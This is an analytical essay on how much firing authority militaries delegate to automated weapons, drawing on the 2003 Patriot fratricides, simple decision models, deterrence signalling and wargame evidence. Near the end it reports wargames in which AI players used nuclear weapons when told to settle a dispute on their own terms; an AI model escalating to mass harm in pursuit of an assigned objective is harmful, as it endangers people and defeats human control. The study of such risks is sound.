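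In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026), a podcast from the US Army War College, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf draw on many wargame runs to warn that machines may rush people into decisions that are efficient in battle but strategically disastrous. They discuss AI in planning and command, and the college's page for the episode includes no record of firing settings. A search for "human in the loop" also turns up the Naval Postgraduate School's *LITMUS Wargame Executive Summary* (2019), but it uses the phrase for people playing inside a computer simulation of naval combat.

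### The Patriot batteries of 2003

No wargame evidence is available, so the most useful evidence comes from the US Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes how the batteries came to rely on automatic fire.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while its automatic mode puts that person on the loop, to supervise. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, whose software handled ambiguous objects poorly. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which came too fast for a person to take part in every step of an engagement. Crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army came out of the war confident in it. Hawley warned against relying on that mode in 1992. The Army continued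 to rely on it, and also cut crews' training and experience.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights in 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the Patriot missile system's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

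On 22 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile of the type that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power and did not answer the battery's challenge. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery as a contributing factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters, not that it was firing automatically. The battery could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry does not name the firing mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile.

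Commanders then took back some of the authority. According to Hawley, they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently so they could check a target again before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

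The official findings, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, suggest that the officer meant to fire, because the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile". If so, the forgotten mode mattered less. If Hawley is right, commanders had added a restriction but left the automatic setting unchanged, and one ambiguous word removed the restriction.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing even in self-defence without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, but Iraq fired no more of them. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

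This case supports the hypothesis only in part. The original reason for automatic mode still held, since Iraq was still firing missiles and Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The number of friendly aircraft should have prompted a rethink. People also took authority back twice within a few weeks, though each time only after someone had died. The strict rule that replaced automatic fire lasted at least 14 years, which suggests that a restriction can be as hard to reverse as a delegation.

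### Why a setting might stick

One possible cause is that the person taking over lacks a current picture of what is happening. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people who supervise an automated system are slower to notice problems and then take longer to regain control and act correctly, but gives no times for these delays. Supervisors can also lose the skill of running the system by hand. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The British inquiry thought that a fuller view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Training had also not prepared crews to question what they saw. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power institute, said of the unrealistic air battles used in practice that "all it trains you to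 do is just react".

This evidence shows that people take over badly, but it doesn't show that they decline to take over because they expect to do it badly, which the hypothesis requires. A player who expected that might have good reason to leave the machine in charge. Restoring oversight is also slow. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes an operational test of new software and a new battalion control centre, both meant to correct the failings of 2003. In that test, mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common.

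Taking back control during an attack also takes time. A Patriot crew can change the mode quickly, but working out what the system was doing takes longer. The time available to the crew in the Tornado case is disputed, with the Ministry of Defence putting it at about a minute and Hawley's 2007 report at less than ten seconds. The crew could have questioned the track if it had a minute, but there was little point in trying if it had less than ten seconds. The ministry thought that a delay would probably have led the system to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed.

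The design of a weapon can make it harder to take back control. Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, Hawley writes, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement, so a crew cannot take back control gradually. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The hypothesis, however, is about what happens after an attack. Lack of time explains why a player would keep the setting during an attack, but it applies in a lull only if the player thinks the next attack could come at any moment.

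A third possibility is that players fear narrowing a machine's authority will look weak. If they loosened a setting to show resolve, as RAND's players did, they may worry that tightening it again will suggest the opposite. This is the most speculative of the four causes, since no published account describes a player who kept a setting for that reason. The Patriot case is slight evidence against it, because commanders restricted their own batteries during an invasion and the Air Force then restricted them much further. However, they were winning and had no rival to whom they needed to show resolve by leaving the launchers on automatic.

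The fourth cause, that nobody has the job of reviewing the setting, has the best support. Hawley's 2007 report says that Patriot moved "by degrees" from manual control to supervision over 25 years, while training, procedures and staffing changed little. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, found a similar drift in their study of 28 air-defence systems. Problems with human supervision had led to some tactical changes but no fundamental reassessment of whether adding more automation was wise. The crews' orders didn't give them a reason to raise the question either. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

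However, an army drifting for decades is a poor model of a team playing for an afternoon. A wargame could also hide this cause, because an organiser who asks every team for its setting at each move has in effect scheduled a review. To find out whether players forget, the organiser would have to keep the old setting in force until they brought it up themselves.

### When keeping the setting makes sense

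A player can also keep a setting for longer than seems necessary without forgetting anything or worrying about appearances. Suppose that machine control gains 100 points through its speed if an attack comes during a move, but loses an average of 10 points a move through wrongful firing, whether or not an attack comes. Human control scores 0. Changing the setting in either direction loses 5 points because the handover takes time and causes confusion.

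If the chance of an attack is *p*, delegation scores 100*p* − 10. A player who starts with human control loses another 5 by switching, so delegating is worthwhile only if 100*p* − 15 is above 0, or *p* is above 15%. A player who has already delegated scores 100*p* − 10 by doing nothing and −5 by taking authority back, so taking it back is better only if *p* is below 5%. Between 5% and 15%, the best choice is to keep whichever setting is already in place.

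| Move | Chance of attack | Setting at the start | Score if kept | Score if changed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | Human control | 0 | −12 | Keep |
| 2 | 12% | Human control | 0 | −3 | Keep |
| 3 | 20% | Human control | 0 | 5 | Delegate |
| 4 | 12% | Delegated | 2 | −5 | Keep |
| 5 | 7% | Delegated | −3 | −5 | Keep |
| 6 | 3% | Delegated | −7 | −5 | Take back |

The chance of attack is 12% in both the second and fourth moves, yet a person is in charge in one and the machine in the other. In the fifth move, delegation has become disadvantageous, but ending it would be worse for the player than keeping it for one more move. An analyst who saw only that the threat had fallen from 20% to 7% and the machine was still in charge might wrongly report that the player was unable to give up delegation.

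This reasoning covers only one move. A player who expected the chance to stay at 7% for two moves should switch at once, losing 5 points rather than the 6 lost by waiting. A player who expected the same level of threat for five moves should keep the old setting only within a narrower range, between 9% and 11%. The points lost by switching can therefore justify a short delay after the danger has eased, but not a long one.

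The range also depends on what is at stake. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare the two errors a Patriot crew could make. Failing to launch might lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If machine speed were worth 1,000 points in the example instead of 100, a player would delegate above 1.5% and take authority back only below 0.5%. It could then make sense to stay in automatic mode through long quiet periods. This assumes a person would be too slow to stop the missile. If an operator could approve the shot in time, machine speed would be worth far less, and the case for automatic mode would be weaker.

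### Expiry times and reviews

The destroyer captain's order let the ship's defences fire at missiles until 16:00, when control would return to a person unless somebody renewed the authority. An open-ended order would have left firing decisions to the machine until somebody intervened.

A known expiry time can also make the handover easier, because the crew can start studying the screens at 15:45. Suppose this reduces the handover penalty from 5 points to 1, and renewing the order carries no penalty. Letting the order lapse then scores −1 and renewing it scores 100*p* − 10, so the captain should let it lapse whenever the chance of attack is below 9%. At 7%, a person takes over, and the captain loses 1 point instead of the 3 lost by leaving the machine in charge. At 12%, the captain renews the order and keeps the faster defence.

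If the crew does not prepare, the handover still carries a 5-point penalty and the captain should still renew at anything above 5%. The expiry time then only forces a decision, which is useful mainly when nobody was making one. Too much paperwork can do harm. If renewal needed an admiral's approval and carried a 5-point penalty, the captain would let the order lapse at 12% even though the protection was worth having.

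An order can also expire while missiles are approaching. The captain could write that the authority lasts until 16:00 or the end of any attack then under way, whichever is later. Alternatively, a named officer could check every hour whether the reason for the setting still holds. If that officer is too busy to check, the setting stays as it is, so the ship keeps its automatic defence, but the machine may keep its authority for too long. That may be an acceptable risk for a gun that only shoots at incoming missiles. Authority to attack should probably expire, since a delay in renewing it usually does less harm than an attack nobody still wants.

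For a weapon that is out of contact, a built-in timer may be the only way to take authority back. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a military drone that starts a countdown when it loses its link. If the link has not returned when the countdown ends, the drone flies to a set area and circles there. A similar timer could cancel the drone's permission to fire. SIPRI (2020), a Swedish peace research institute, warned in work with the Red Cross that autonomy puts more time between a decision to use force and its consequences. A timer that cancels permission to fire would limit that delay.

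Any expiry has to apply to the firing authority itself. According to Hawley, the Patriot launchers were on standby while the automatic mode stayed on, so a review that checked only the launchers would have found nothing wrong. The review also has to come soon enough to matter. The second shootdown came 11 days after the first, while Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18.

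## Do players foresee how the other side will read their choice?

An opponent who learns that a ship's defences now fire by themselves may interpret this as self-defence, a show of resolve or preparation for an attack. Whether players foresee that interpretation involves three questions: do they think about it at all, do they predict it correctly, and does the prediction change their choice?

A team can consider how the other side will read its choice without predicting that reading correctly or letting the prediction influence the choice. Suppose an American team puts its defences on automatic and expects China to see a purely defensive step. If the Chinese team concludes that an attack is coming, the prediction was wrong. If the Americans would have chosen automatic fire even if they had known this, the prediction did not influence their choice.

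An organiser could measure all three. The discussion before each move would show whether players raise the opponent's view without prompting. Each team could write down how it expects the other side to interpret its setting, while the other side writes down what it actually concluded. To find out whether predicting affects the choice, the organiser could ask half the teams for their prediction before they choose and the rest afterwards, then compare the settings.

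Published exercises have measured almost nothing about whether players foresee how the other side will read their choice. RAND's players used autonomy settings to signal resolve, so they must have thought about how others would read them, but RAND's summary does not compare the reading they expected with the one they got. Hoover's Taiwan Strait game and CSIS's crisis games used scripted opponents, so players had no real reading to predict. No published exercise appears to have tested whether players changed a firing setting because of how they expected the other side to read it.

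### Delegation as a commitment

There is a serious argument for using a firing setting as a signal. A threat to fire often fails because the opponent expects whoever made it to back down. If a machine will fire regardless, nobody can back down. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

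Horowitz gives the example of a blockade of Cuba enforced by machines. During the missile crisis of October 1962, US warships blockaded the island to stop Soviet weapons from reaching it. A Soviet captain could hope that President Kennedy would hesitate to sink a ship and risk nuclear war. If uncrewed American ships had fired on every vessel that crossed the line and nobody could call them off, the captain would have had no reason for that hope and would have had to turn back or lose the ship.

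But Kennedy's freedom to decide was useful, since he could let through a Soviet tanker that was clearly carrying only oil. People also misread signals during the real blockade. *Sixty years after the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Ruhl, 2022) recounts that a Soviet submarine captain wanted to launch a nuclear torpedo in response to American depth charges that turned out to be non-lethal. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed the launch, which nobody could have done on a submarine with orders to retaliate automatically.

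Machines can also make a commitment look weaker. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines the United States replacing its soldiers on the border between North and South Korea with robotic sentries. The soldiers are too few to stop an invasion, but their deaths would make it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war. Robots cannot die, so South Korea might doubt that the United States would still defend it. RAND, however, found that uncrewed forces may not look like a weaker commitment.

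As one remedy, Leys considers programming weapons to strike North Korea automatically once enough of its troops cross the border. South Korea would have to believe that the United States would not call the weapons off at the last minute, so the weapons would need to cut contact with American commanders as soon as a strike was triggered. A computer fault or a large military exercise could then start a war that nobody wanted.

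### What the opponent has to know

This kind of commitment deters an opponent who knows about the setting, believes it, and has time to avoid triggering it.

The Soviet Union reportedly built a system, Perimeter, that did not meet the first condition. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion and it could not reach the military leadership, it would pass nuclear launch authority to officers in a bunker. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, note that Moscow did not tell the Americans about it. According to former Soviet officers, it was meant to calm their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if retaliation was certain anyway. An American who discovered the system could easily have misjudged its purpose.

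*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) uses another blockade to show what happens when the opponent does not know about the weapons or they do not work as announced. In it, uncrewed craft attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance, and the defender tries to warn an approaching enemy.

| | The warning gets through | The warning does not get through |
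|---|---|---|
| The weapons behave predictably | Both sides know where the line is and what happens there. Sacks considers this the most stable case. | The defender knows what will happen, but the attacker has to guess. |
| The weapons behave unpredictably | The attacker believes in a line that the weapons may not enforce. | Neither side knows what will happen. |

The table doesn't show how long a visitor has to respond to a warning, and a warning that gives a ship enough time could be nearly useless to an aircraft. Suppose the defender sends a radio warning when a visitor is 10 kilometres from the line. A ship moving at 15 metres a second has about 11 minutes to turn away. A jet flying at 250 metres a second has 40 seconds, and its pilot may need most of that to ask for orders.

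The more an attacker could lose, the less firmly it has to believe a warning to be deterred. Suppose an attacker gains 10 points by crossing the line if nobody fires and loses 40 if somebody does. If *q* is the chance of fire, crossing scores 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* on average, or 10 − 50*q*, so it is worthwhile when *q* is below 20%. An attacker who thinks a human commander would fire only 10% of the time will cross.

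Now the defender announces that machines will certainly fire. The attacker thinks there is a 25% chance that this is true and a 75% chance that a person is still deciding. The chance of fire becomes 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 32.5%, and the attacker should stay away. Any belief above about 11% that the announcement is true would be enough. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) similarly argues that a claim to have automated nuclear weapons could work even on an opponent who seriously doubts it.

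The result changes if the attacker can send an uncrewed boat and would lose only 5 points if the boat were lost. Crossing then scores 10 − 15*q*, so the attacker should cross unless it thinks there is at least a 63% chance that the announcement is true. Sending the boat would also help the attacker find out whether the announcement is true.

The opponent must also believe that it will be safe if it complies. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, warns that delegation can undermine this belief if the delegation is hard to reverse, or if the opponent is unsure whether it can be reversed. In another of Leys's scenarios, an autonomous American submersible that has lost contact sinks a Chinese cruiser during a ceasefire. American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the other submersibles, and China breaks off the negotiations.

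### How people read an automated threat

Surveys provide better evidence than games on how a threatened side interprets delegation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, surveyed British members of Parliament and the public about a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Some respondents were told that a computer would launch the weapons automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while others were told that people would control the launch.

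Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the automated threat. The MPs did not find it any more believable on average, but were nine points more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. The sample included just over 100 MPs, though, so the nine-point difference could reflect the answers of only a few people.

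A player who wanted to look resolute would not welcome some of these reactions. Compared with a vague threat, the automated threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support higher military spending and become less willing to give up nuclear weapons. The public, but not MPs, also thought an accidental launch was more likely when a computer was in charge. To predict how the other side would read the choice, a player would therefore need to know whether the public's or the MPs' reading mattered.

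The surveys measure how people react to a threat, not whether the person making it would have predicted their reaction. Respondents are also told that the automated system exists, whereas a real government would have to work that out. The threat was nuclear, so it is unclear how people would respond to an automated missile defence or a swarm of armed boats.

### A setting nobody can see

In a real crisis, an opponent can see little that shows how much control people have over a ship's weapons, because the same ship, with the same radar and missiles, can have a human in, on or out of the loop. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report by Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, says that rival forces can see an uncrewed craft's position, movement, lights and sometimes its weapons. They cannot readily tell whether a person is controlling it remotely, or in what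 circumstances its program allows it to shoot. A navy could put a special light on its autonomous craft, but a rival would have to trust it to use the light honestly.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* points out that the setting can also change when a craft loses contact. A rival might correctly identify a craft as remotely controlled, jam its signal, and then face a machine that makes its own decisions.

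A government has trouble proving to others which setting it has chosen. Schwartz and Horowitz note that publishing the software could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to claim falsely that they have automated. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green compare a commitment that nobody can see to tearing out the steering wheel without being able to throw it out of the window. The driver can no longer steer, but the other driver can't see that and has no reason to swerve.

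Leaders can stake their reputations on a public statement, and a rival's spies may confirm it. Sacks also suggests that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation could show determination. But the opponent would see only what the defender chose to show, and an operator could switch the weapon back an hour later.

A rival could test the setting by sending a craft close to the ship and watching what happens. CNAS mentions that a rival might aim to gather this kind of intelligence. The ship's crew may not be able to tell the test from an attack, and if the defences fire, the rival learns about the setting but loses the craft and possibly the people aboard it.

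Even an opponent who knows the setting may misunderstand its purpose. Sacks draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that a state can make itself safer without threatening others when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Secrecy about autonomous weapons makes that difference hard to see. Automatic defences are especially ambiguous because an attacker needs them too. A fleet that plans to fire first will expect missiles in return and want its defences ready before it fires.

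### The same exercise from two sides

In RAND's game, Japan and the United States put their missile defences on full autonomy during an exercise, and China only watched. Another opponent might have reacted differently. In a hypothetical case, a fleet plans a three-day exercise 100 kilometres off a rival's coast. Before it begins, the admiral orders the ships' defences set to fire automatically at missiles that come within 15 kilometres, but a person must still approve any shot at an aircraft.

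The admiral considers this a cautious order. The rival's aircraft harassed the fleet last year, and the defences should shoot only at missiles already launched. The admiral thinks that if the rival finds out, it will see that a surprise attack is less likely to succeed.

The rival's commander sees warships gathering off the coast with their radars on. The commander learns from an intercepted message that the defences are on automatic, but not what they may shoot at or how far away. The commander also knows that an exercise can hide preparations for war.

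Suppose the commander thinks that 2% of such exercises are cover for an attack, and that a fleet would put its defences on automatic before 90% of real attacks but in only 30% of ordinary exercises. Out of 1,000 exercises, 20 would be cover for an attack, 18 of them with automatic defences. Of the 980 ordinary exercises, 294 would also have them. The chance that this fleet is about to attack is therefore 18 out of 312, or about 6%.

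That is still low, but almost three times the commander's original estimate. According to CNAS, the side that can attack effectively first is likely to win a naval missile battle, so even a small chance of attack may be alarming. The commander disperses the coast's missile launchers to protect them. The admiral sees them moving and concludes that the automatic setting was necessary.

The admiral could make the setting less alarming by using it every time the fleet sails. Once the rival knew this, the setting would no longer be evidence of an attack, and the commander's estimate would stay at about 2%. But it would also stop being evidence of resolve, so a player has to choose between reassuring the opponent and impressing it.

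Announcing the order in advance could also help. The rival would learn that the defences fire automatically only at missiles within 15 kilometres. It could not check that the system would spare aircraft, but it could keep its aircraft beyond that range.

The commander might also pay little attention to the setting. CSIS concluded from its games that the balance of AI capabilities was unlikely to affect how risky players thought escalation was. Or the rival might have an automated system that a large exercise could trigger, like the one Leys imagines in Korea. The admiral would then have to predict both how a machine would classify the fleet and how a person would interpret it.

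### Rules for uncrewed craft

The 2023 CNAS and Hoover Institution tabletop exercise on a crisis off the Philippines was largely about avoiding this sort of misunderstanding. Shugart drafted possible rules of behaviour for uncrewed craft, and Hoover's Jacquelyn Schneider helped design the exercise to test them.

Existing rules often apply only to vessels and aircraft with crews. In March 2023 a Russian fighter jet dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. Shugart writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the fighter's actions would have violated a US-Russian safety agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The definitions in a 2014 US-China agreement also appear to exclude uncrewed warships.

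A representative of Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project, attended the event and described it. The participants included current and former US officials, military officers, diplomats, academics and experts from AI companies. They discussed a draft of Shugart's paper, then turned to a scenario set in 2030 in which China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands and the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. They split into groups and imagined how the crisis might develop, depending on which rules were in place before it began.

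Shugart's proposals ranged from a promise that the United States could make alone to a detailed agreement with China.

| Option | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Unilateral declaration | The United States, perhaps with its allies, promises that its uncrewed craft will follow existing safety agreements. |
| Small changes to existing agreements | China and the United States agree that the same rules cover uncrewed craft. |
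| A broader agreement | Both sides ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, warn each other when a craft is out of control, and define areas where such craft would operate unarmed. |

These rules mostly concern how craft move, communicate and carry weapons, not who approves an attack. The workshop's questions included a possible "shoot second" declaration, in which a state promises that its armed autonomous craft will return fire but never fire first. But CNAS considers a craft's programmed firing rules a poor subject for an agreement because the other side could not verify them.

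Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that workshop participants concluded the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. The workshop was designed to make them think about misunderstandings, so this policy judgement shows only that experts can consider how the other side will read their behaviour when asked to. They might not think of it themselves while deciding whether a ship's defences should fire automatically.

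The exercise is also weak evidence that players would correctly predict how the other side would read their choice. Neither CNAS nor Founders Pledge mentions a live Chinese team whose reaction could have tested their predictions. The groups compared rules that were already in place, so their advice is closer to reflection than to foresight during play, and the published accounts describe no player changing a setting because of what China might think.

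Shugart warns that a unilateral declaration could make China more suspicious because the United States would be moving first. A Chinese official who saw the declaration as an attempt to gain an advantage would be partly right. One reason CNAS gives for moving first is that whoever defines a problem early gains an advantage, and countries that refuse to join can be labelled "rogues".

Shugart writes that scenario exercises suggest the rules may also be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. Both sides might prefer to use uncrewed craft for limited confrontations in which nobody dies, which Shugart calls a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. In a crisis, a player who expected the other side to interpret a drone's behaviour by the peacetime rules could be badly wrong.

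One objection to unilateral rules is that they surrender an advantage. If American craft always keep a safe distance, for example, Chinese boats could force them out of an area by driving straight at them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States "likely isn't giving away much", because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. Breaking Defense adds that a public declaration could put pressure on China to moderate its behaviour, and that predictable American craft would at least not add to the confusion. Under the CNAS proposal, the United States could also suspend the rules at any time.

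Shugart's reply is convincing for rules about avoiding collisions, since the United States has little reason to want craft that collide with things. It is less convincing for a promise not to fire first. If the first effective attack is likely to decide a naval battle, craft that have to wait for the enemy to fire may not survive to fire back.

The reply also makes the declaration less reassuring. If American craft would have behaved the same way without it, China learns little about American intentions. Using the right to suspend the rules in a crisis would also send a signal, which China could misread. The United States might suspend them only to protect its craft from harassment, but China might conclude that the craft were about to attack.

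## How much can so few exercises show?

Most players in these exercises sat at a table, in no danger, and talked before they decided. The game about nuclear command networks took three hours, according to *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023), a book chapter on designing such games. The officer facing eight fast missiles had 33 seconds. That difference matters a lot for some decisions about delegation but hardly at all for others.

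### Minutes at a table, seconds at sea

People usually grant authority in advance and have time to think about it. The destroyer captain could consider the two-hour order and ask the officers for their views. Officials who advise a president on a new weapon also confer first. A slow discussion imitates these decisions fairly well, so the exercises are most informative about what authority people will grant before an attack.

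The exercises provide almost no evidence about what an operator does during an engagement. A person on the loop has to notice a wrong track, doubt the machine and stop it within seconds, perhaps at the end of a long watch. Players who decide that somebody will supervise the weapon are assuming that this person will cope, but the crew of the USS Vincennes did not. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A player with ten minutes and an airline timetable would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

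Organisers can shorten the discussion only up to a point. If six people have 33 seconds to agree on a firing order, the exercise will mostly measure how fast they can talk. Players also know that something is about to happen because they are in a wargame, whereas a real crew may have waited months for its first missile.

Experiments with one person at a screen come closer. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets had seven or ten seconds per aircraft, then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% among members of the public of similar age and education. They failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in 44% of trials,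 but that may reflect confidence in their own first answer as much as distrust of the machine.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but Hoover's teams showed no detectable response to the AI's accuracy. People may pay more attention to a system's record when they judge one aircraft than when they set a policy for a fleet, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The cadets also never chose how much authority to give the adviser, so their results are evidence about the supervisor the tabletop players were relying on, not about the decision to delegate.

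### Who plays, and what they risk

More of the players are analysts and former officials than serving operators. Even when serving officers play, the organisers may not be studying their decisions. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés, who represent their armed forces at embassies, faced an AI-run Russia in a fictional Arctic crisis. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) says the purpose was to test the AI as an opponent, not to evaluate the attachés' decisions.

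Former officials are reasonable stand-ins when the question is what a president should allow, as in Hoover's game, but much poorer ones for a captain who has trained on the weapon and will be aboard if it fails.

Serving officers might be more willing to delegate. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read about an AI technology and rated their trust in it and support for it from one to five. The descriptions differed in whether the AI made battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. A baseline description specified neither. Officers generally distrusted these technologies, but their support for battlefield AI under machine oversight was about 6.5% higher than for the baseline, and significantly higher than their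 trust in it.

Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare that goes against their preferences because their services are already planning for it. If so, a wargame played by civilian experts could underestimate how often officers would delegate. But the survey is only loosely comparable with a wargame, because an officer can support the Army's adoption of a weapon and still refuse to put it on automatic near a fishing fleet. The respondents were also the officers Lushenko could reach, not a representative sample of US officers.

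A second experiment at the same colleges varied nine features of an AI weapon at random. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports that trust averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the weapon was fully autonomous and 0.68 when it shared control with a person. Whether China or Russia had the same technology made no significant difference to trust. This does not rule out the idea that fear of a rival's machines leads to delegation, because a frightened commander could hand authority to a machine without trusting it. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis.

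The wargames also did not reproduce real danger, and its absence could push players in either direction. Players who cannot drown may be content to approve each shot slowly, but they may also be content with auto-fire because they will never meet a dead fisherman's family. League and Dawson (2026), who both work at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality". If they are right, the restraint in Hoover's 2025 session is a little more impressive, since the players held back in a setting that encourages action. But those players did switch the AI on, and requiring human approval let them do so while still feeling careful.

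### What a menu suggests

On Hoover's American menu, the setting in which the AI picks the target and a person fires came between full automation and full human control. That position makes it look like a sensible compromise even before players think about missiles, and Keating's group recommended much the same thing. An organiser could test whether the position affects players' choices by adding a setting in which the AI fires while an operator watches, and removing the one in which a person does everything. If players then moved towards the new middle setting, the range of settings offered would have partly influenced their decision.

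Small cues can affect how people play even when nobody intends them to. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation, players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though the map had no such labels. Reddie and colleagues, who worked on the game, argue that designers have to make trade-offs between a result they can analyse, a realistic setting and players who care what happens.

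A realistic order delegating firing decisions to a machine specifies the firing setting, the targets, the distance and the duration. With only three options for each, players could write 81 different orders, so 48 teams might each write a different one. Offering only "in", "on" and "out" lets an analyst count the results, but it loses the limits on targets, distance and duration. Scripting the opponent makes teams easier to compare, but players may care less if their first decision cannot change what happens next.

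### None out of five

Suppose five groups play a game and none delegates. If the true rate of delegation among such groups is *p*, the chance of seeing no delegation in *n* groups is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For five groups that rate is about 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05, so nearly half of all such groups might delegate even though none of these five did.

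| Groups, none of which delegates | Highest true rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 48 | 6% |

Hoover's paper doesn't report how many of its 48 teams chose auto-fire, so the last row is not its result. Keating's unanimous session probably belongs near the top of the table, though the number of groups is unknown.

Even these limits are too optimistic. The formula assumes that the groups are independent and are a random sample of the population being studied. Groups at one session hear the same briefing and may talk to each other during breaks, so their decisions may not be independent. A thousand teams of Washington analysts would give a very precise estimate for Washington analysts, but the rate among destroyer captains could still be quite different.

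A single game has the same problem in reverse. RAND's strategic game went from a one-ship blockade to a missile attack on two fleets. Even if only 5% of such games would go that way, RAND could have happened to run one of them. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The game does show that people can get from the blockade to the missiles by steps that each seemed reasonable to them. That is useful to a planner who had thought it impossible, but it doesn't help estimate how likely it is.

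Officials do not always wait for stronger evidence before considering new policy. After the Army's half-day cyber exercise, which deliberately used a dire scenario, Breaking Defense reported that the Army was considering a "risk continuum" policy on when to give AI agents more freedom.

### Playing it again, with people or machines

Organisers rarely repeat games because players and umpires are expensive. League and Dawson accept this, but object that most of the games they have reviewed that were described as analytic had too few control runs and did not properly account for error. They want designers to repeat games many times, changing one thing at a time.

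In League and Dawson's own trial, AI players played two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, that had a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, and again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. In an earlier study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. League and Dawson suspect that the objective mattered more than the players' character. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game, unlike Payne's, let players write their own moves, so they cannot tell which difference explains why their results differed from his.

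The president's three priorities could have affected delegation in the same way. All of Hoover's human teams received them, and Lamparth and colleagues removed them only for the language models. Nobody knows whether human teams would have chosen a different firing setting if avoiding escalation had been the first priority instead of the last.

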